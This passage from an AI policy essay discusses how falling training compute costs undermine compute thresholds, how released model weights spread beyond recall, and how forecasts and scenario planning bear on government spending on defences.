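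Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Suppose a government sets the limit at one-hundredth of the compute that a dangerous model would need today. Better methods would use up that margin in 4.2 years at 3-fold a year, in 18 months at 20-fold, and in less than 14 months at 60-fold. In the extreme case, one consumer graphics card would be enough to train such a model, and Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably have become unworkable by then.

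He rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse and recommends a conservative approach, partly because nobody may be able to tell when it is too late. The argument can hold even if 60-fold isn't the most likely rate, and the researcher behind that figure settled on 20-fold. But it depends on early action costing relatively little, as Barnett says the measures he proposes for now would. If they turned out to be expensive, b would be larger and the case for planning around the fastest rates would be weaker.

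Those rates concern training, and a model that someone else has trained spreads much more easily. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once people have copied a model's weights, a government can't recall them, and other developers can use them to train smaller models. The deadline for preventing the spread is therefore the release of the large open model, which may come a year or more before a comparable model runs on a home computer.

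The forecast also affects which defences are worth paying for. A World Bank presentation of the argument by Gundlach and colleagues contrasts two cases. If only large models have advanced abilities, protecting them from theft is crucial, since running a stolen model costs far less than training one. If small models have those abilities too, both poorer countries and cybercriminals get better tools. Guarding a few data centres would then achieve less, and governments would need to put more effort into making software and other likely targets harder to attack.

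Some planners prepare for the early case without estimating its date. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several scenarios in which a Chinese developer produces a model at the level of Claude Mythos, including one where the weights are released publicly without announcement and one where the model stays inside laboratories and ministries. Scenarios like these can help a government plan its response for the first weeks, but they aren't enough to decide how much to spend, because that depends on how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would cause.
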